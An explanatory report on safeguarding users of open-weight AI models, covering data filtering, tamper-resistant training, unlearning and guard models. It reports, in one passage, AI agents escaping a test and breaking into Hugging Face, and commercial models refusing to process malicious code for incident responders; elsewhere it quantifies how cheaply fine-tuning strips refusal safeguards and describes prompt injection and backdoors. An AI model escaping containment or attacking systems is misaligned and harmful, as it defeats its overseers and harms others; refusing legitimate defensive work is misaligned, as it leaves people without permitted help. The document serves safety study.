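# Protecting the users of open AI systems without closing them

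## What makes an AI system open, and what its users need protection from

An AI system is open if people outside the organisation that built it can obtain it, run it on their own computers and change it. Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open in this sense. Anthropic's Claude is not, because people can use it only through servers they do not control.

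A large share of the available AI models are open. *Open Weight Models* (2026), a survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, found that 51% of the 96 models it covered are open in some way. Hugging Face, the best-known site for publishing and downloading models (a model hub), hosts more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

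People choose open models to keep their data on their own computers, to adapt a model to their own language or trade, and to avoid depending on one company. Open access to a model also lets others strip out its safeguards, hide malware in a model file or run a server that deceives its users. Keeping every model on its developer's servers would prevent some of these harms, but the models would no longer be open. The question is how much protection users can have while the system stays open.

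### The parts of a system

Building a model begins with training data, such as text, images or recordings. A training program uses the data to adjust a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the finished model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights because they hold the result of a very expensive process and because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

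A file of weights needs software to load it, pass it the user's words and turn its calculations into an answer. Other software may connect the model to tools that let it read files, browse the web or run programs. A model with such tools is an agent, and engineers call the software around it a harness, as Hall explains in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. All of this runs on computers that somebody controls.

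Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish the model (data, code and weights) from the system (the model, the infrastructure it runs on and the product built with it). They treat safeguards as an attribute of the system. For example, a developer can build a chatbot on an open model that lacks a moderation filter and add one to the system.

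Each part can be public or private independently of the others. Four common arrangements differ as follows.

| | API-only service | Open-weight model | Open-source AI | Decentralised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private | Usually private | Described in full; shared where the law allows | Varies |
| Training code | Private | Usually private | Public | Varies |
| Weights | Private | Public | Public | With the participants, whole or in pieces |
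| Running software and tools | Provider's choice | Deployer's choice | Public code; deployer's choice of tools | Software on each participant's machine |
| Hosting | Provider's servers | Any computer strong enough | Any computer strong enough | Computers with many owners |

An API, or application programming interface, lets outside programs send requests to a provider's model. The deployer is whoever sets up and runs a system, and may also be its user. Decentralised AI trains or runs on computers that many parties own, with no single operator in charge. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay uses the term more loosely for any AI that people run locally or on their own servers instead of renting.

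Some releases don't fit neatly into the table. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, comes with its data and code but has limits on use. Terms also change between versions. RedMonk notes that OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then made gpt-oss open, and that the Chinese company Moonshot tightened its licence between its K2 and K3 models. Users therefore need to check the terms of the specific version rather than rely on the brand.

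### Four freedoms, and an argument about degrees

The main formal definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the body that has looked after the definition of open-source software since 1998. Under it, a system counts as open source only if everyone is free to:

- use it for any purpose without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
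- share it, changed or unchanged, for any purpose.

The freedom to modify a system is of little use without the materials needed to do so, so the definition requires releasing the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data itself may stay unpublished if its owner cannot share it, as with patient records. Some people object that anything less than full access to the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of questions and answers, responds that a stricter rule would confine open source to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed, including Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5. Llama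 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

Most of the models that people download and call "open source" are open-weight, meaning their weights are public but most of their other components are not. In the Stanford HAI article, Landay calls this "open distribution". A person can run such a model but cannot see what its makers trained it on.

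People disagree about whether such a model is partly open or simply not open. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says that open source "is not a gradient, it is a binary", because degrees of openness blur the test of whether people have the four freedoms. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and the licences that cover them. A strict definition prevents misleading use of the label, while a spectrum is more useful to someone who wants to know what they can check for themselves. Neither guarantees safety. The Open Source Initiative deliberately leaves responsible development out of its definition, as "a separate conversation".

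### Nobody can recall published weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary on the spectrum of openness at the public release of weights. After that, more people can access the model, and they can customise it more easily and run and adapt it locally. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company then restored the previous version. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A model hub can delete its copy of a dangerous model, which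 deters many casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

The developer of an open model cannot push a repair to a copy on someone's home computer, so the owner has to hear of the fix and install it. But nobody can take that copy away. Users of closed models did not have that assurance in 2026, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. The government later lifted the controls, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) cites the episode as an example of how organisations can lose important capabilities through decisions they have no part in.

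### One home user and five dangers

Suppose a person who runs AI at home downloads a compressed copy of an open-weight model from a model hub. A volunteer, not the developer, made this copy by storing each weight less precisely so that the file fits on an ordinary computer. (A changed copy, whether compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, is a derivative.) She runs the model inside an agent that can read her files and email. She installs a skill, an add-on package of instructions and code, to help with her accounts. When a job is too heavy for her machine, she sends it to someone else's remote computer.

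Her reasons are common. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members value control over where the model runs, where their data goes and whether the system stays stable. They regard commercial APIs as opaque, changeable and invasive. The study also found that people are held back by a steep learning curve, weaker performance than closed systems, and hardware that cannot handle some work. She needs the remote computer because of this hardware limit.

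A downloaded model file or skill may contain ordinary malware. A model's weights may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries before they reach a user, and Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains make it easier for a single person to insert something malicious.

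A model can also cause harm that nobody intended. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes transcription tools that added racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments to patients' medical records. Volunteers who fine-tune a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the damage. Because about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, a flaw in one popular model can appear in many products at once.

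Prompt injection is a danger specific to agents. A web page or an email can contain hostile text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a sentence telling it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. This can happen even when the model file has no flaw and the model's makers have no ill will, and the harm it can do depends on the agent's permissions. François and colleagues list the limited defences against prompt injection as a significant gap in open AI safety.

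A dishonest remote operator could read and keep what a user sends, run a cheaper model than the one she asked for, or alter the answer. All of these may look like normal service to her.

Finally, other people may use a model against her, even if she never uses AI herself. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues point to deepfakes and phishing messages, which are harder to trace when made with a privately run model, because the person running it can remove any labelling. Nothing she installs on her own computer can stop a stranger from making such material.

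### Whom a safeguard serves

An older argument about computer security bears directly on this. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and a consortium of hardware makers planned "trusted computing", a set of security features for personal computers. One was remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software the computer is running so that another computer can check it. In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) welcomed most of the plan but objected that attestation did not distinguish software that protects a computer's owner from software that protects a computer against its owner. Schoen said in the EFF announcement that helping owners defend their machines was progress, but "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys is not."

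Some AI safeguards likewise serve the person running the system, such as a virus scanner for model files or a prompt asking for confirmation before the agent sends money. Others restrain that person, such as training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon.

A safeguard that serves the person running the system can be removable, because that person wants it to work. If she turns it off, she bears most of the risk, and she may have a good reason, such as a scanner flagging a file she knows is safe. But intruders and the agent itself must not be able to turn it off. Schoen's Owner Override, a remedy for attestation, made a similar distinction. An owner who was physically present at the machine could deliberately choose what the attestation would report, but a virus could not.

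A safeguard meant to restrain the person running an AI system fails if that person can remove it, because the people it is meant to stop have a reason to remove it. Openness therefore makes such safeguards much less reliable. Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds the model can easily disable a filter that sits outside it. Enough further training can remove even safeguards built into the weights, so they think developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

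The same software can protect users or obstruct them, depending on who controls it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face's first choice for investigating the attack was commercial American models, but their safety restrictions, which were meant to stop attackers, led them to refuse to process some of the malicious code. Hugging Face had no way to lift those restrictions, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

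The deployer and the user may be different people, which creates two complications. An employer who runs an agent for its staff may want limits that employees cannot lift, and Schoen accepted this because the company owns the machines. But to protect the home user who uses a remote computer, a safeguard has to restrain the operator, who owns that computer. Schoen admitted that Owner Override would rule this out, so people could not rely on remote machines whose owners they distrust. He thought Owner Override was worth this loss, though the loss is considerable for someone who sends private work to strangers' computers.

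### A test for "without closing"

Whether a safeguard closes a system depends on whether people can still inspect, run, modify and share the system after someone adds the safeguard, and on who controls the override.

Moving a model behind an API fails both tests, because outsiders lose access to the weights and the provider decides what happens to each request. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the service sent requests that its safeguards had flagged, including some on biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model, according to *Project Greenhouse*. A malware warning on a model hub passes both tests if the user can read the reason for it and still download the file.

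Licences are less clear-cut. A licence that bans certain uses takes away the freedom to use the system for any purpose, but those uses remain technically possible and the ban may restrain very few people. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Attestation shows why asking about the four freedoms alone is not enough. Under the 2003 design, an owner could still change any program on her computer, but a bank's website could demand an attestation and refuse anyone whose software was not on its list. She would still be free to modify her software, but whoever wrote the list would decide which changes she could make and still use the site.

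### Where the disagreement lies

People who want to protect the users of open systems differ on where to put the main effort, though many would combine several approaches. Some would build protection into the weights, so that it travels with every copy. Others favour filters and permissions that each deployer chooses and adjusts. A third group would concentrate on the model hubs, where one check on a file can protect everyone who later downloads it. A fourth would verify remote computers, so that users need not take an operator's word. A fifth sees the release itself as the decisive moment and thinks developers should delay or restrict the release of some models.

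The choice between these views depends largely on whether safeguards in the weights still work after people modify the model, whether safeguards that users can switch off still protect them, and whether openness helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

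## The case for building safeguards into the model's weights

Anyone who holds an open model can disable its external filters, and derivatives of the model may not include them. The argument for this approach is that a safeguard against misuse has to be in the weights to stay with the model.

Much of the work behind this view comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models; the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the institute's researchers accept that external filters help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. They rate training data curation and a full-access audit before release as the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

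Safeguards of this sort restrain the person running the model, so of the home user's five dangers they address only misuse by other people.

### Why refusal training is shallow

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, a long first stage spent learning to predict the text in an enormous collection. Developers then fine-tune it, partly on examples that show it declining dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes which answers the model gives but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and the abilities return quickly because the model does not have to relearn them.

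*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI found much the same with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose refusal rate on unsafe requests fell close to zero after further training while its general abilities held up.

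Researchers who favour safeguards in the weights want to change what the model can do, because safeguards that change only what it will say don't last long. They try to do this in four main ways: keeping hazardous material out of the training data, training the model against simulated attacks, suppressing hazardous knowledge it has already acquired, and confining such knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can remove.

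### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is the simplest of these safeguards. If developers filter a subject out of a model's training data, an attacker can't uncover knowledge of it by removing an outer layer of protection, and has to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

The main experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that lacked specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. For safety they worked with a proxy, a public set of exam questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Their filter had two stages:

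1. A program searched every training document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each one really dealt with the target topics. Documents that scored above a threshold came out.

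The first stage is a plain word search and takes very little computation. Even when the team used both stages on all the data, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion tokens formed a finishing stage with more scientific and instructional text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the word search flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in pretraining, but in the finishing stage they sent flagged documents to the classifier and kept any that it cleared.

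| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | None | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Finishing-stage documents removed | None | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biothreat proxy, options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either version of the biology test. In the version that scores each option separately, the model cannot compare the options and use their wording as a clue, and there the filtered models did little better than chance. Their general abilities barely changed. (The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it would be wrong to conclude that filtering improves a model.)

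O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on text about the missing topics. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled the added safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This matters for open models because most people who fine-tune them are not trying to remove safeguards.

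Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers reply that a person who can search for the passage gains little from having a model read it, which is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a task that draws on dozens of papers. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, made the models worse at using the supplied text. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

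Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch them, whereas a model can produce abusive text without any precise knowledge.

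### OpenAI's contrary result, and the trials of 2026

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had also filtered the data for gpt-oss, using the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both to answer without refusing. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but its performance was "not off trend".

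This result counts against the idea that any reduction in hazardous data will help. It is weaker evidence about thorough filtering, because a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive when a dataset is halved. The two models also differed in other ways, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models shared a design and an amount of training. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering may be sensitive to how developers carry it out, and complain that developers rarely report in model cards how much data they removed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that most effective mitigations come after pretraining because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

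In 2026, several teams tested whether filtering keeps working as models grow. None trained a filtered model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in *Deep Ignorance*, but they covered a range of sizes, so their results show the direction of the trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of an article that contained a medical sentence. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods had a stronger effect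 on larger models.

They also tested the common worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the best token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

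The trials' results vary more on how hard it is to restore the filtered knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. Larger models lost more of their ability on viruses, and reversing the loss cost more. Yet even at 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100.

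O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this point, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They hoped that a scarcity of data would hold attackers back. The proxy questions and documents they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This barrier hardly exists for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. The protection from filtering therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can get the removed material elsewhere. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes that missing information is the sole reason the *Deep Ignorance* models relearned slowly.

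### Training against simulated attacks

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and tries to make its safeguards harder to remove. The best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

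L_capability(θ) + λ · E[L_safety(a(θ))]

- θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights.
- L_capability(θ) is a score that rises as the model gets worse at ordinary work. In TAR it combines the model's errors in predicting harmless text with a penalty if its internal activity drifts away from that of the original model.
- a is a simulated attack, a short course of fine-tuning meant to undo the safeguard. The developer runs it on a copy of the model.
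- a(θ) is the set of weights that the copy has after the attack.
- L_safety(a(θ)) is a score that rises as the attacked copy becomes less safe, for example because it grows more confident about hazardous questions.
- E is the average over the attacks that the developer chose to simulate.
- λ (lambda) sets how much weight resistance gets relative to ordinary ability.

In ordinary safety training, the developer would measure the safety of the model as released, L_safety(θ). With a(θ) in place of θ, the developer measures safety after someone has tampered with the model.

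TAR starts with a model that already has a conventional safeguard. In each round, the developer samples a few attacks, applies each to a copy of the model, measures how unsafe the copies have become, and adjusts the original so that the same attacks would be less effective. The developer also makes a second adjustment to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Tracing exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole attack would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights and calculates the adjustment on that basis.

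The average covers only the simulated attacks, so it does not reward the model for resisting an attacker who uses other data, other settings or many more steps. The score may also look good when nine simulated attacks fail and a tenth succeeds, even though an attacker needs only one that works.

An early version of TAR shows how narrow the resulting protection can be. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. The model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered and continued. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the resistance lasted for the whole simulated attack, though it might not have lasted through a longer one.

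To check for such gaps, the team tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They did not consider attackers who use clever prompts without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR as a comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because independent tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says that dozens of training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning methods within minutes.

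### Unlearning

Unlearning also works on a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. The developer prepares a "forget set" of material to suppress and a "retain set" of material to preserve, then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set but as well as before on the retain set. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it reads text from the forget set.

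The name "unlearning" overstates what these methods do. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of them control what the model says at the moment of release. An attacker, however, cares about how far new training data can change the weights, and a model that gives poor answers at release can still be very easy to teach.

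Researchers tested four unlearning methods on a set of facts that their model had never seen. They applied the methods using some facts about each subject, then fine-tuned the models on other facts about the same subjects. They scored how much of the correct answers each model could reproduce, with higher scores meaning more. The model treated with RMU scored 0.032 before the fine-tuning and 0.257 after it, so a developer who tested the model only as released, without fine-tuning it, would have thought it safe.

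One method makes it hard to teach a model hazardous material. Researchers train a disposable copy of the model on that material and note which internal units change most. They then push those units in the original model into a range where new training has almost no effect on them. Across several families of models, this method resisted relearning better than older ones did.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression into pretraining and combined it with filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone required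 0.10 million tokens, filtering followed by RMU 0.15 million, and the new method 2.09 million.

A twentyfold gain is large, and it increased with model size. But 2 million tokens is still only about a shelf of books. It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi recorded how well a model predicted medical writing, and a model may get better at that partly by picking up the style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions. Both teams used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so neither figure shows how long a real safeguard would last.

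### Hazardous abilities in removable modules

Filtering leaves the developer with a single model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. A developer that also wants a complete version, perhaps for vetted vaccine researchers, has to pay for a second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one run.

The GRAM method adds several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, the main part of the network does the learning. When it trains on virology, the virology module switches on and always learns from the text, while the main part learns from it only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in that module. Before an open release, the developer deletes the module and publishes the rest.

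The team tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much ability as filtering out the same data, and modest fine-tuning did not easily restore it. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models.

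GRAM worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in any real collection of web text. With only half the data labelled, the filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model given 85% of the full training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Once a module begins to specialise, it also seems to absorb what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

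Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more tokens would recover some of the ability, as they would from a filtered model. They also warn that no method can cleanly separate skills that overlap heavily, and the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons.

### Who decides what the model may know

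All of these methods leave a system formally open, since people can still inspect, run, modify and share the weights. But the model's developers have decided what information it may contain, without involving users.

This matters less if users can reverse it. They can reverse filtering if they have the documents and the skill to fine-tune a model. A virologist can spend the same $80 as anyone else to restore what Maiwald and colleagues removed. She can also paste papers into the prompt, which weakens filtering as a defence but helps legitimate researchers. TAR and the method of Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with openness, because they try to stop the model from learning certain subjects at all. To the extent that they succeed, they take away part of the freedom to modify the model, and they restrict a vaccine laboratory as much as a terrorist. When a developer withholds modules,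 it keeps the complete model and chooses who may use it, so that part of the system is closed.

Developers should at least tell users what they have removed from a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, though they held back the filtered dataset as a precaution. Large developers have said that they filter harmful data, but the UK AI Security Institute found no public details of their current methods or of how well they work. This lack of disclosure can harm ordinary users. Some of the filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained gave fluent but completely false answers to medical questions, including one that said dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Someone who does not know that a developer removed medicine from a model has no reason to distrust such an answer. Developers could help by publishing a list of removed subjects and by training the model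 to decline questions about them.

Filters also catch a lot of harmless material. The *Deep Ignorance* word list includes "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". In two sets of test documents, only 58% and 44% of those it flagged were about the target topics. The classifier clears many of the others, but the strong filter doesn't use it. Finer filtering reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. When Rathi and Radford removed medical content token by token, performance in biology still fell slightly. Glarou and Jaggi found that their method hurt biology more than other retained subjects, although far less than medicine.

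When a safeguard weakens a specialised tool, it directly affects the people who need that tool. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues tested became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins when those proteins were left out of its training data, though it predicted the effects on other proteins about as well as before. The developers of two well-known open biology models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, have already left out much viral data as a safeguard.

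Computer security may be the hardest case. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence, since defenders must understand the attacks they are trying to stop. Hugging Face switched to an open model to investigate its July 2026 break-in. The switch would not have helped if the model's developer had filtered out everything about attacks.

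## The case for safety filters that deployers choose and adjust

A team investigating a computer break-in needs a model that will read malicious code, and a primary school does not. A developer who builds safeguards into the weights has to make one choice for both. The developer can instead leave the model's abilities alone and put the safeguards in the system around it, where each deployer can inspect and change them.

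The best-known argument for letting deployers choose and adjust safety filters is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. Their main example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are general questions about biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

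Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but objects to any blanket rule, because some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Since both sides accept exceptions, they differ mainly over how many there are.

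Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not by itself make the case for filters. A filter that reads a phishing email has no more information than the model that wrote it, and they would put the main defences downstream, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. But a deployer can add knowledge of the setting. A nurse and a distressed teenager might ask in the same words how much of a drug is fatal, and a hospital and a school each know which of them is more likely to be asking.

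In November 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University brought more than 45 experts to San Francisco to discuss safety tools for open models. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, participants at this Columbia Convening discussed the premise that no model is universally safe. In the proceedings, François and colleagues compare AI to cars. A safety standard may protect the driver, the passengers or pedestrians, and a larger car may protect its owner while putting others at greater risk. They conclude that safety means little until someone specifies the use and the people affected.

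### How a guard model works

The usual filter is a guard model, a separate and often smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. It can check the user's message before the main model processes it, or the reply before the user sees it. Checking the reply can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

The guard needs a list of harms. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, has 13 categories, including violent crime, privacy, self-harm and elections. Many guards also score messages. Iris Content Guard, which Reflection released in November 2026, gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm. The deployer sets a threshold, and the guard flags any message that scores at or above it. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting at 0.5 and then choosing a threshold by testing the guard on a labelled sample of the service's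 own conversations.

The deployer also decides how the system handles a flagged message, such as by blocking it, warning the user or passing it to a human reviewer. François and colleagues point out that a standard refusal can itself be harmful in some high-risk situations, so a service for people in distress might show a helpline number instead.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore catches 90 harmful messages, misses 10 and wrongly flags 198 harmless ones, so only 31% of its 288 flags are correct.

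This seems low for a filter that is right about 98% of harmless messages, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. In general, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

- p is the share of messages that are harmful.
- r is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches (the recall).
- f is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags.

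If half the messages were harmful, 98% of this filter's flags would be correct. Many test sets contain roughly equal amounts of harmful and harmless text, so a filter's precision on a test can be much higher than its precision in use.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. The table adds two invented settings to the example.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
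|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught, of 100 | 98 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 harmless messages | 990 | 198 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 31% | 70% |

A children's service might choose the low threshold. A wrongly blocked homework question delays the child by a minute, but a message the filter misses could come from an adult trying to groom the child. Hospital staff ask about overdoses, wounds and sexual health all day, and they are trained to recognise a bad answer. With 990 false alarms, they would probably stop using the system, and some of the delays could affect patients. If the guard scores each category separately, the hospital might therefore choose the high threshold for questions about drugs and injuries and keep a low one for replies that could reveal a patient's records.

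### Fixed categories and written policies

Changing a guard's threshold changes how strict it is, but not how it defines harm. Fixed-category guards such as Llama Guard learn from large numbers of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained this way isn't given the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. A deployer who disagrees with the policy has to retrain the model.

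OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The deployer supplies a written policy and the text to judge, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one on fake reviews. Because the model takes the policy as input each time it runs, the deployer can change the rule by editing the policy.

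Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, a non-profit with $27 million that grew out of work by Columbia and Mozilla. ROOST builds free tools that smaller platforms could not easily make themselves, such as software that recognises known images of child abuse and screens where human reviewers work through reports. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, said that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

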